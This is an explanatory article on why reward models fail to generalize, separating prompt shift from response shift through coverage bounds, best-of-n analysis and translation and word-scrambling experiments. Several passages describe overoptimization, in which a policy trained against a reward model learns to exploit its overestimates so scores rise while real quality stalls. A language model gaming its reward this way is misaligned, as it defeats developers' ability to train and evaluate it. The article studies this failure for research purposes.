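# Prompt shift and response shift in reward model failure

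## How a reward model scores responses, and the two ways its inputs can change

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers of large language models use it as a stand-in for human judgement, since asking a person to rate every response would be slow and expensive. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model, called the policy, writes responses, and training adjusts it towards the kind that the reward model scores highly. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, also lists data filtering and best-of-n sampling as other uses. In best-of-n sampling, a system draws n responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

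In all these uses, the reward model scores text that nobody has labelled. It learned from a fixed set of prompts and responses, and it is useful only to the extent that what it learned generalizes to new text. It can fail to generalize because the prompts are new or because the responses come from a new source. The first problem calls for labels on new topics and the second for labels on the new model's responses, so it matters which one caused a failure, but many test sets cannot distinguish them.

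### Training on pairs

Each training example for a reward model consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the response that a human or AI judge thought better. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual way to collect these comparisons. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers, then sample two responses per prompt from that model and ask annotators to choose between them. The reward model therefore learns from responses written by one version of one model, or at best by a small mixture of models.

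To get from choices to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 account of how comparisons come out. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives the method in a few lines. Suppose every response has a hidden strength $p > 0$, and a judge picks response 1 over response 2 with probability $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Write each strength as $p = e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ can be any number, and divide top and bottom by $e^{r_1}$. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ this gives

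$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a large positive gap gives nearly 100%. Because the probability depends only on the gap, adding ten to both scores doesn't change it, and a score of 4 can only be interpreted relative to another score.

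Training then looks for the parameters that make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Equivalently, it minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

The loss on a pair is about 0.20 if the chosen response leads by 1.5 and about 1.70 if it trails by 1.5. Training therefore adjusts the model most on pairs it ranks incorrectly and very little on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. The loss doesn't directly constrain the scores of responses outside the data. Those scores depend on the features the model happened to learn during training.

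The formula does not specify how $r$ is computed. An explicit reward model is a language model with an added output layer that converts its internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number. An implicit reward model computes its score as $\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which measures how much more probability a trained language model $\pi_\theta$ assigns to the response than a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does (usually the same model before training), scaled by a constant $\beta$. Any language model trained with direct preference optimization, a method that skips the separate reward model, also defines an implicit reward model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that explicit and implicit reward models can share the same data, starting model and loss, and differ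 only in how they compute the score. A process reward model scores the individual steps of a solution, such as the lines of a mathematical argument, and typically learns from labels that mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect.

### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Pairwise accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response labelled better. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a success, so random scoring yields 50%. Because annotators' choices are noisy, the best attainable accuracy is usually below 100%.

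Confidence, unlike accuracy, depends on the size of the score gap. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the larger of the two Bradley–Terry probabilities for a pair, so it is never below 50%. For a score gap of 1.5, $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$, so the model has 82% confidence that the higher-scoring response is better. Over many pairs with that gap, a calibrated model would be right about 82% of the time. A model that is right on only 70% of them is overconfident by 12 percentage points.

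Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps over a test set. In the standard version, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, adopted for image and text classifiers, the evaluator sorts predictions into $M$ bins of equal width by confidence. Each bin then contributes the distance between its accuracy and its average confidence, weighted by its share of the $N$ predictions:

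$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

If the 82% group above fills one bin and makes up a quarter of all test pairs, it adds 3 points to the ECE. Because the ECE uses absolute values, telling overconfidence from excessive caution requires looking at the individual bins.

A reward model's calibration can change while its accuracy stays the same. Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged, since no pair changes order, but raises an 82% confidence to 95%. In practice, however, the two are related. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of the reward models on RewardBench 2 and found that it correlated strongly, though imperfectly, with the benchmark score. The correlation was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise constraints. The paper suggests that this is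 because one small slip ruins an answer of that kind, which makes confidence a poorer guide to correctness. When a reward model is used on new data, its scores can warn users of a fall in accuracy only if confidence falls too.

### Prompt shift and response shift

A prompt arrives and a generator, meaning whatever model or person writes the responses, answers it. The distribution of prompt–response pairs therefore splits into two factors:

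$$D(x,y) = \rho(x)\,\pi(y \mid x).$$

The probability of a prompt-response pair is $\rho(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)$, where $\rho(x)$ is the probability of prompt $x$ and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the generator responds to it with $y$. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) write the distribution of the reward model's training data as one such product and the distribution of the data it scores in use as another. They then bound the error resulting from the shift with a separate coefficient for each factor.

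Prompt shift is a change in the prompt distribution $\rho$ while the response distribution $\pi$ stays the same, and response shift is the reverse. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two factors to classify data as in-distribution if both match the training distribution and out-of-distribution otherwise.

Suppose a company trains its reward model on everyday chat questions, all answered by a Llama model. Prompt shift occurs if law firms then sign up and ask the same Llama model about leases and contracts. Response shift occurs if the company keeps its old chat users but replaces the Llama model with one from the Qwen family, so that the reward model scores a different family's answers to the same questions. Both shifts occur if the Qwen model answers the legal questions.

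Comparison data also depend on the labelling rule, which is the probability that the judge picks a given response over another. Both definitions hold this rule fixed. If the annotators or their instructions also change, some of the apparent reward model error may only be disagreement between two sets of judges.

### Why the two are hard to separate

New prompts usually lead to different responses, even from the same generator. The Llama model in the example has not changed, but its answers about leases contain statutes, caveats and defined terms that its chat answers never did. This is nominally pure prompt shift, but the reward model's input also contains unfamiliar response text, so a fall in accuracy could come from the prompts or the responses.

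An experimenter can isolate the effect of the prompt by changing it and keeping the response text fixed. LeVine and colleagues did this with machine translation, pairing, for example, a French article with English summaries. Few generators would produce such a pairing unless asked to. Theirs is the best-known controlled study of the question, but its main finding, that changed responses hurt accuracy more than changed prompts, rests on translated and scrambled text rather than responses from a second generator.

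Comparisons between existing datasets have the opposite problem, because everything moves at once. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others of the same broad type. Three of their datasets concern helpfulness:

| Dataset | Mean prompt length (tokens) | Mean preferred response (tokens) | Source of the labels |
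|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 162 | 56 | Human choice between two responses |
| HelpSteer3 | 565 | 389 | Graded preferences from several annotators |
| UltraFeedback | 182 | 275 | GPT-4 ratings on several dimensions |

An 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels reached 79.3% accuracy on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs and 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful. Roughly 7 points of this 18-point drop seem to reflect a harder or noisier test set rather than distribution shift, because the same kind of model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself reached only 72.6% there. That leaves nearly 12 points to be explained by differences in prompts, responses and labelling rules, and Le and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data how much each contributes.

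Lin and colleagues call such test sets mixtures and keep them separate from their controlled tests. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with labels from the same annotators. For response shift, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts, had two Llama 3 models write new responses, and asked GPT-4 to label the new pairs using the dataset's original procedure. Both designs largely hold the labelling rule constant, whereas the cross-dataset comparison does not control for it. The news test still has the same problem as the legal example, because summaries of news articles read differently from summaries of Reddit posts.

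### Three sources of response shift

The formula for response shift shows that $\pi$ has changed but not how. The studies that use the term have changed $\pi$ in three quite different ways.

The easiest way to produce shifted responses is to edit existing ones. Researchers translate them, paraphrase them, or insert, delete and replace words at random. Editing lets them control the size of the change precisely, and a good paraphrase or translation should preserve the meaning, so that the old label still applies. Random edits may not preserve it, and LeVine and colleagues concede that when many words are edited, it is unclear whether the response labelled better is still better.

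Another way to change the responses is to have a different generator answer the same prompts. Length, formatting, tone, typical mistakes and overall quality all change together, and the new responses need new labels. This is closer to what happens when a developer reuses a public reward model on a new language model. It is also part of what RewardBench 2 measures, since its responses come from 20 models and, in some cases, from people. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so a low score could reflect prompt shift, response shift or both.

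Responses also shift when someone selects or trains a generator to score highly on the reward model. We can think of each score as true quality plus an error. Suppose a system samples eight responses of equal quality and keeps the one with the highest score. Because their quality is equal, the one it keeps is always the response with the most favorable error. All eight came from the original generator, but the distribution of selected responses has shifted towards those the reward model overrates.

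Reinforcement learning carries this further, because it changes the policy until such responses become common, then pushes it toward text that the original model would almost never have written. Ackermann and colleagues describe the result, called overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, stalls or declines. In their analysis the prompt distribution stays the same, so the whole effect counts as response shift. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) adds that as the policy drifts, scores can become miscalibrated as well as easier to exploit.

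Of these sources, only optimisation against the score amounts to a search for the reward model's errors. A translator or an unrelated language model produces unfamiliar text without regard to the score, so the reward model's errors on that text can be too high or too low. Optimisation favours overestimates, and more optimisation finds larger ones. A reward model that loses only a few points of accuracy on translated responses, or on answers from another model family, may therefore still fail badly once a policy is trained against it.

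## A bound that separates new prompts from new responses

A reward model can make larger errors when the prompts and responses it scores are further from its training data. Tang and colleagues express this as an inequality. Suppose the true reward $r^*$ and the model's score $\hat r$ both lie between 0 and 1, and let $e = \hat r - r^*$ be the error on one prompt–response pair. The size of the average error under a new policy is at most the root mean squared error on the training data times a coverage coefficient. That coefficient is at most a prompt factor times a policy factor, so one can calculate how much each kind of shift raises the bound.

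### Deriving the bound

Let $\rho_{\text{label}}$ be the distribution of the labelled prompts and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the generator that wrote the labelled responses. In use, the prompts follow a distribution $\rho$ and the responses come from a policy $\pi$. Each pair then has a ratio

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\rho(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

which is 10 if the pair turns up ten times as often in use as in the training data. Multiplying by $w$ converts an average over the training data into an average over the new data. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product cannot exceed the product of the two root mean squares, then gives

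$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e]\big| = \big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w\,e]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[e^2]}.$$

The root containing $w$ is the coverage coefficient $C$, and the root containing $e$ is the root mean squared error. Because $w$ averages 1 over the training data, $C$ equals 1 when the distribution has not changed and exceeds 1 otherwise. The quantity $C^2 - 1$ is the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

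Since $w$ is a prompt ratio times a response ratio, Tang and colleagues can define one factor for each:

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{\sum_x \frac{\rho(x)^2}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}}, \qquad C_{\text{pol}} = \sup_{x}\sqrt{\sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}},$$

and $C \le C_{\text{prompt}}\,C_{\text{pol}}$. Each sum equals the average of the squared ratio over the training distribution. The symbol $\sup_x$ means that the policy factor comes from whichever labelled prompt shows the largest change in responses. This keeps the two factors separate, but it can exaggerate. If a policy answers 99% of prompts exactly as before and reaches a factor of 10 on the other 1%, its policy factor is 10, while the coverage coefficient without any prompt shift is only about 1.4.

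### A growing topic and best-of-16

Take a reward model with a root mean squared error of 0.1 on its training data. Suppose that one topic grows from 5% of prompts to 50%, and that the prompts within the topic and outside it keep their old proportions. The prompt ratio is 10 on the topic and $0.5/0.95 \approx 0.526$ elsewhere, so

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{0.05 \times 10^2 + 0.95 \times 0.526^2} \approx 2.29.$$

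The average error can therefore reach 0.23 even when the same generator answers in the same way. Whether it does depends on how the errors are distributed across topics. A reward model that overrates responses by 0.44 on the growing topic and by 0.02 elsewhere reaches this limit. One that overrates every response by 0.1 has the same training error, but its average error stays at 0.1 after the shift. If a model overrates half the responses on every topic by 0.1 and underrates the other half by 0.1, its average error stays at zero.

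*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that the chi-squared divergence between best-of-n and ordinary sampling is at most $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$. The policy factor is the square root of 1 plus this divergence, so it is at most $n/\sqrt{2n-1}$ for best-of-n sampling. The bound can be checked by ranking responses by score. Let $u$ be the share of ordinary responses that score below a given one. It is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single random response and has density $n u^{n-1}$ for the best of n. The square of this density averages $n^2/(2n-1)$ over that interval, and ties between scores can only lower the average.

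For $n = 16$, the policy factor is $16/\sqrt{31} \approx 2.87$, which allows an average error of up to 0.29 if the prompts stay the same. If the topic grows as well, the factors multiply to about 6.6, and the limit rises to about 0.66. This limit slightly overstates the danger, because reaching it would take an error of about 2.4 on some pairs, and no error can exceed 1.

Best-of-n is more likely than a change of topic to come close to the bound. Cauchy–Schwarz is exact when the error is proportional to $w$, meaning that the reward model most overrates the responses whose share has grown most. A topic becomes more common for reasons unrelated to the reward model, but in best-of-n, $w$ rises with the score, and an overestimate raises the score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can reduce real quality by constructing cases in which best-of-n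 falls short of a good comparison policy by an amount that grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$ times the root mean squared error. The policy factor also grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$. With a training error of 0.1, the bound reaches 1 at about $n = 200$ and no longer rules anything out.

### Small changes add up over a long response

Best-of-n limits how far the policy can move because it can make a response at most $n$ times as likely as before, but a trained policy has no such limit. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. If the changes at different positions are independent, the average squared ratio of new to old probability for the whole response is the product of the averages for its tokens.

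Suppose that at each step the training generator picks either of two words with probability 50%, and the new policy picks them with probabilities of 55% and 45%. The ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, and their squares average 1.01. Over 300 tokens this compounds to $1.01^{300} \approx 19.8$, so the policy factor is about 4.4. This allows more amplification than best-of-16, even though a reader would hardly notice the change.

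The factor depends heavily on response length. At 56 tokens, the average length of a preferred response in the Anthropic Helpful data, the same change gives a factor of only 1.3. At 463 tokens the factor passes 10, and a training error of 0.1 no longer implies any limit below 1. These figures are only an illustration because real tokens are not independent, but other work also finds exponential growth. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) studies the same ratios as a way to reuse responses from an older policy in training, and finds that the variance of the full-response ratio includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of remaining tokens.

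### Text that the training generator almost never writes

For the derivation, Tang and colleagues assume that the training data gives some probability to everything that occurs in use and that the coverage coefficient is finite. If a new generator writes something the old one never would, the ratio divides by zero and the bound gives no limit.

A language model rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities make the bound nearly as useless. If a second generator starts 20% of its responses with a stock phrase that the training generator uses once in a million responses, that phrase alone contributes $0.2^2/10^{-6} = 40{,}000$ to the average squared ratio, so the policy factor is at least 200. With a training error of 0.1, the bound on the average error is then at least 20, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1.

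Developers who train a policy usually track a different distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio and so is much less sensitive to extreme ratios. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most 1.8 by Mroueh's formula, and the stock phrase has one of about 2.3 if nothing else changes. These values are similar, but the corresponding policy factors are 2.87 and 200. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for penalising the chi-squared divergence during training, partly for this kind of reason. They point out that a learned reward can track the true reward closely on a base policy's behaviour and still differ from it by any amount on behaviour that the base policy rarely or never shows.

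But a huge factor does not mean that the reward model is wrong. The stock phrase may be harmless, and a reward model that ignores it will score the rest of the response as well as ever. The bound depends only on the probabilities of texts and the size of the training error, not on which features the reward model has learned. According to Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, theorists have mostly avoided the question of which features a model learns by assuming a linear reward over fixed features. When a neural reward model scores responses from another company's language model, the features probably matter more than the ratio.

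The bound could hardly be much tighter without information about the errors beyond their average size. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any method of choosing responses with an imperfect reward model, there is a case in which the result falls short of some comparison policy by at least a quarter of that policy's factor times the root mean squared error. The proof covers factors of 4 and above.

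### Squared error is not ranking accuracy

Everything so far concerns the numerical distance between a score and the true reward, but pairwise accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. A model that adds 0.3 to every true reward has a root mean squared error of 0.3 but ranks every pair correctly. A model whose scores are all within 0.01 of the true rewards can still misorder pairs whose true rewards differ by less than 0.02.

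This gap matters especially for prompt shift. Each comparison uses two responses to the same prompt, so a reward model can score every response on a topic too high without misordering any pair. If that topic becomes more common, the average error rises, and so does the bound, but best-of-n still picks the same responses. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that pairwise labels do not normally reveal the squared error, so the 0.1 in these examples is an assumption, and a developer could not measure it on a validation set.

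Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to squared error for similar reasons. Multiplying every score by a positive constant changes the squared error but not the behaviour of best-of-n. They also note that the chi-squared divergence enters the theory only because earlier authors chose squared error. They instead measure the share of pairs on which the reward model and the true reward disagree, counting a pair as half a disagreement when only one of the two has a tie. They show that neither measure controls the other in general.

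Their analysis includes a ranking version of the amplification argument. Since best-of-n makes no response more than $n$ times as likely, the disagreement on pairs of a best-of-n winner and an ordinary response is at most $n$ times the disagreement on ordinary pairs. A reward model that misorders 2% of ordinary pairs could therefore misorder up to 32% of pairs that include a best-of-16 winner. Real reward models disagree with their labels far more often than 2% of the time. Even allowing for noise in the labels, an accuracy of around 80% puts the limit well above 100% for $n = 16$. The ranking version therefore bounds a more relevant quantity, but the bound is not useful for reward models of ordinary quality either.

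### Prompts, rollouts and labels

Tang and colleagues derive the reward-shift bound as part of a larger result about RLHF that also covers the error from testing a policy on a finite sample. They use the full result to advise on how to divide a budget among prompts, rollouts (sampled responses to a prompt) and preference labels.

If every rollout takes the same compute and processing prompts takes none, the bound is smallest with one rollout per prompt and as many prompts as possible. If processing a new prompt takes compute $c_{\text{prefill}}$ and generating a response takes $c_{\text{decode}}$, the best number of rollouts per prompt is $(c_{\text{prefill}}/c_{\text{decode}})^{2/3}$, or 1 if that is larger. For example, if a prompt takes eight times as much compute as a response, the best number is four. Adding prompts and rollouts scored by the same reward model reduces only the sampling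 error and does not change the reward-shift term.

Labels can lower that term in two ways, by reducing the training error and by bringing the training distribution closer to the policy's. Tang and colleagues give no formula for how many labels to collect, but their definitions, which allow $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to be a mixture of generators, give some guidance on which responses to label. If a fraction $c$ of the labelled responses to every prompt comes from the new policy, no response can be more than $1/c$ times as common in use as in training, so the policy factor is at most $1/\sqrt{c}$. With 10% of the labels on the new policy's responses, a factor that might have been 200 or infinite drops to at most 3.2. However, the training error now includes errors on the new responses, so the reward model has to learn to score those well too. A policy that is still training also keeps changing, so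 its old responses gradually stop covering its new ones.

### Does the bound make response shift worse?

In the example above, best-of-16 has a slightly larger factor than the growing topic only because of the numbers chosen. If the topic had grown from 1% of prompts to 50%, the prompt factor would be about 5.0, well above the 2.87 for best-of-16. The inequality multiplies the two factors, so a response factor of 3 raises the bound as much as a prompt factor of 3.

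Prompts are also strings of tokens, so the prompt factor can grow exponentially too if new users phrase everything a little differently. In HelpSteer3, prompts are longer on average than the preferred responses. Compounding therefore does not by itself show that response shift is the greater concern. A better reason to worry more about responses is that optimisation favours those the reward model overestimates, while users seldom choose their prompts to exploit it. But this gives no reason to expect a larger error from an unrelated generator than from an unrelated set of prompts.

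The bound also cannot explain why LeVine and colleagues found changed responses more damaging than changed prompts. An English-language dataset assigns almost no probability to a French article, a French summary, or a string of scrambled words. Both factors become enormous under such changes, so the bound places no useful limit on the error in either case. Any difference between the two must come from what the reward model learned to attend to, which can be determined only by measurement.

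## Changing one side at a time with translation and scrambled words

The claim that response shift does more damage than prompt shift goes back to a short paper that LeVine and colleagues at Scale AI posted in November 2023. An early version contained only an experiment with scrambled words, and the current version adds one with translation. In both experiments, they changed only the prompt, then only the responses, then both. They kept the reward model and the human labels the same throughout.

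The reward model was *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023) from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. It is an explicit reward model built on DeBERTaV3, a language model for reading text rather than writing it. It is small, with about 440 million parameters, according to the model card of *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, a later model of the same type, which lists it as 2.4 times the size of a model with 184 million. OpenAssistant trained it on four preference datasets. LeVine and colleagues took their test pairs from one of these, Summarize From Feedback, in which each prompt is a text and the responses are two summaries that people chose between.

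### Translating the text, the summaries or both

For the translation experiment, LeVine and colleagues put the prompts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish by machine. These are the averages over the three languages:

| Prompt | Responses | Pairwise accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | −2.0 | 10.8% |
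| English | Translated | 65.7% | −6.6 | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | −7.9 | 19.8% |

Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, and translating the summaries lowered it by 6.6, about 3.3 times as much. Translating both lowered it by 7.9 points, close to the sum of 8.6. The match is even closer when each loss is measured as a share of the model's advantage over the 50% that random scoring would achieve. Translated prompts removed 9% of that advantage and translated summaries removed 30%. Applying one loss after the other predicts an accuracy of 64.3%, almost exactly the measured figure. There is no sign that either shift makes the other worse.

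In the row with both translated, accuracy is slightly lower still in all three languages, falling from 65.5% to 64.5% in French, for example. This rules out the mismatch between an English post and translated summaries as the cause of the earlier drop. If the mismatch were the cause, translating the post as well should have raised accuracy, because the languages would match again.

Accuracy varied across the three languages by only 0.2 points with translated prompts and by 1.2 points with translated summaries. A quirk of one language is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but this is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would give, because the same reward model scored translations of the same English data each time.

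ECE rose from 14.5% to 20.0% with translated summaries but fell to 10.8% with translated prompts, so the model was better calibrated on foreign-language posts than on English ones. Changes in its confidence probably explain this. The difference between average confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the ECE, and the two are equal when a model is overconfident in every bin. If the model was overconfident in every bin here, its average confidence was about 86.8% on the English pairs, 81.1% with translated prompts and 85.7% with translated summaries.

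Translating the posts noticeably narrowed the score gaps but reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy fell a lot when the summaries were translated, yet the score gaps barely narrowed. Someone who monitored only confidence would therefore see the mostly harmless change but get little warning of the harmful one.

The better calibration on translated prompts is also less impressive because it depends on the model having started out overconfident. If a model starts out well calibrated and its confidence falls more than its accuracy, it becomes underconfident and its ECE rises.

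### Scrambling words

Translation gives only one size of shift per language. To vary the size, LeVine and colleagues gave each word a set probability of an insertion, a deletion or a replacement by a random word. They ran ten trials, which guards against chance in the choice of words but not against peculiarities of the reward model or the dataset.

One of their sample prompts asks for thoughts on whether a relationship "can be fixed or not". At a probability of 25%, the question becomes "whether this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". At 75%, it ends with "relationship booming be or alacrity cimetidine". The random words seem to come from a large dictionary, and neither a language model nor a person is likely to write them in a summary.

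LeVine and colleagues plotted accuracy, confidence and ECE against the probability of an edit, with separate curves for editing prompts, responses and both. Scrambling the prompts lowered accuracy modestly and barely affected calibration. Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy and confidence by less than the researchers had expected.

When responses were mildly scrambled, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became more overconfident and the ECE rose. With heavier scrambling, confidence dropped sharply, closing the gap with accuracy. At the heaviest level, calibration was excellent, even better than on the original English summaries.

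The paper doesn't test why this happens, but confidence depends on the gap between the two scores, which suggests a reason. When two summaries contain only a few random words, most of what the model learned to reward or penalise is still there, so the scores stay well apart. The random words may even widen the gap if only one summary loses something important. When both summaries are mostly random words, little distinguishes them, so their scores are close.

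### Good calibration near chance accuracy

The following hypothetical figures have the same pattern as the response curves. They are not measurements from the study.

| Scrambling of the summaries | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 85% | 13 |
| Mild | 62% | 81% | 19 |
| Extreme | 51% | 53% | 2 |

The model in the last row has the best ECE, but it is barely more useful than a reward model that gives every response the same score. A reward model with constant scores has a confidence and an accuracy of 50%, so its ECE is zero even though its scores contain no information about which response is better.

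Low confidence can still serve as a warning. Suppose a developer uses the reward model to label training pairs and discards every pair with confidence below 70%. Under extreme scrambling, this rule would correctly discard nearly everything. Mild shift is more dangerous for anyone who filters by confidence, because under mild scrambling the rule would keep a large share of the pairs, and many of their labels would be wrong.

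Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning don't normally apply such a filter. A confidence of 53% corresponds to a score gap of only 0.12, but best-of-n keeps the higher-scoring response however small the gap. At 51% accuracy, that choice is almost random, even when the reward model is well calibrated. How calibration changes while a policy trains against the reward model is a separate question, because the policy's responses are fluent and score highly.

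### Detecting a shift from the scores

LeVine and colleagues also tested whether the scores themselves can reveal a shift. They adapted the energy score, a method for spotting unfamiliar inputs to a classifier. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_0$ and $y_1$, it is

$$S(x, y_0, y_1) = -\log\big(e^{r(x,y_0)} + e^{r(x,y_1)}\big).$$

The energy is about −2.2 for scores of 2 and 0.5, and about 0.8 for scores of −1 and −2.5. A high energy therefore means that both responses scored low, and the method treats this as a sign that the pair is unlike the training data. The method needs only the scores, so it also works on a reward model available only through an online service.

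The paper reports two measures of how well this works. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted pair has a higher energy than a randomly chosen ordinary pair, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. FPR@95, by its usual definition, is the share of shifted pairs that slip through when the threshold lets 95% of ordinary pairs pass. The averages over the three languages are:

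| Translated part | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 63.1% | 68.8% |
| Responses | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

LeVine and colleagues conclude that response shift is easier to detect than prompt shift. AUROC supports this in all three languages, but FPR@95 is slightly better for prompt shift, mainly because of an unusually good result for French prompts. The energy score outperformed the simpler method of treating low confidence as a sign of shift.

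These results are weak in practice. If 1,000 of 10,000 incoming pairs contained translated summaries, the detector would flag about 285 of them at the threshold above, along with 450 of the 9,000 ordinary pairs, so most of its alarms would be false. The task is also easy, since a simple language-identification program would separate French summaries from English ones almost perfectly.

The energy score looks more useful for batches. If energies follow roughly bell-shaped distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 72.8% means that translated summaries raise the average energy by about 0.86 standard deviations. That shift would be easy to see in the average of a hundred pairs, but hard to detect from any single pair. A developer could use it to notice that the incoming data has changed, and then look for the cause.

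The formula also has two weaknesses that better data would not fix. First, the energy depends on the overall level of the scores, which training on score gaps leaves largely unconstrained. Subtracting 3 from both scores, for example, raises the energy by 3. Second, both scores can be low because both responses are bad, so two poor English summaries could be flagged as shifted when they are not.

The other weakness is more serious for reinforcement learning. A policy that learns to exploit the reward model's errors produces responses with high scores, and high scores mean low energy. By this measure, those responses would look more familiar than ordinary ones.

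### Translation and scrambling treat the two sides unequally

Translating or scrambling a response can change which response is better, but doing the same to a prompt usually can't. The design is therefore not fully symmetrical, even though it applies the same treatment to prompts and responses.

When one of two English summaries is clearly better, an annotator who reads both languages should still choose it if the post is translated into French. If the summaries are translated instead, the annotator compares texts that the translator has rewritten. A mistranslated name may spoil the better summary, or the translator may turn an elegant sentence and a clumsy one into equally plain French. A reward model that judged the French summaries perfectly would then disagree with some of the labels given to the English ones, and the study would count each disagreement as an error.

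It is possible to estimate how much label damage would explain the whole effect. Suppose the reward model is still right 72.3% of the time about which translated summary is really better, but a fraction $q$ of the old labels now point the wrong way, independently of the model's errors. Measured accuracy is then

$$0.723\,(1-q) + 0.277\,q = 0.723 - 0.446\,q.$$

The measured drop of 6.6 points requires a $q$ of about 15%.

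That is probably too high for a good translation. For *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated a well-known English test set for reward models into 23 languages and asked native speakers of three of them to choose between the translated responses. At first the speakers' choices matched the original labels on 84% of the pairs in Hindi, 87% in Indonesian and 80% in Spanish. After the researchers filtered and corrected the data, agreement rose to 94%, 95% and 98%. The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to annotators' mistakes, such as preferring a helpful but harmful answer when the correct choice is a refusal.

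If the remaining 2% to 6% of disagreement reflects labels that translation reversed, the formula gives a loss of about 1 to 3 points. The true loss for the summaries could be higher, because two summaries of the same post often differ only slightly, and a translation error can easily reverse which one is better. The paper describes no comparable check of the summaries by native speakers.

Reward models also did 1% to 3% better when Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate instead of a weaker open translation model. This effect of translation quality overlaps with label damage, so the two shouldn't be added together.

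*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) tested translation in the other direction and reports that translating non-English responses into English before scoring them gave unreliable rewards. This suggests that the translation itself made the rewards less reliable, since the paper's reward model was strongest in English. But the check used only 100 pairs per language, with GPT-4o as the judge.

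Subtracting 3 points for label damage would still leave a loss of nearly 4 points from translated summaries, compared with 2 from translated prompts. So translated summaries probably do hurt this reward model more than translated prompts, but the ratio of 3.3 is much less reliable.

Scrambling has the same problem in a worse form, because even mild editing affects almost every summary. If each word has a 25% chance of being edited, a ten-word summary has only about a 6% chance of staying unchanged, and an edited word may be the one that carries the main point. A 300-word post gets about 75 edits, but posts usually repeat their main points, so a reader can often still tell what happened.

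Editing both summaries with equal probability can therefore damage one more than the other. If the better summary loses its key word and the worse one loses an adjective, a sensible judge would switch its preference. Some of the apparent overconfidence under mild scrambling could come from the reward model judging the edited texts confidently and correctly in cases where the label no longer fits. The curves can't show how much. Under extreme scrambling, even a perfect judge would have an accuracy near 50%, because the labels would no longer describe the text.

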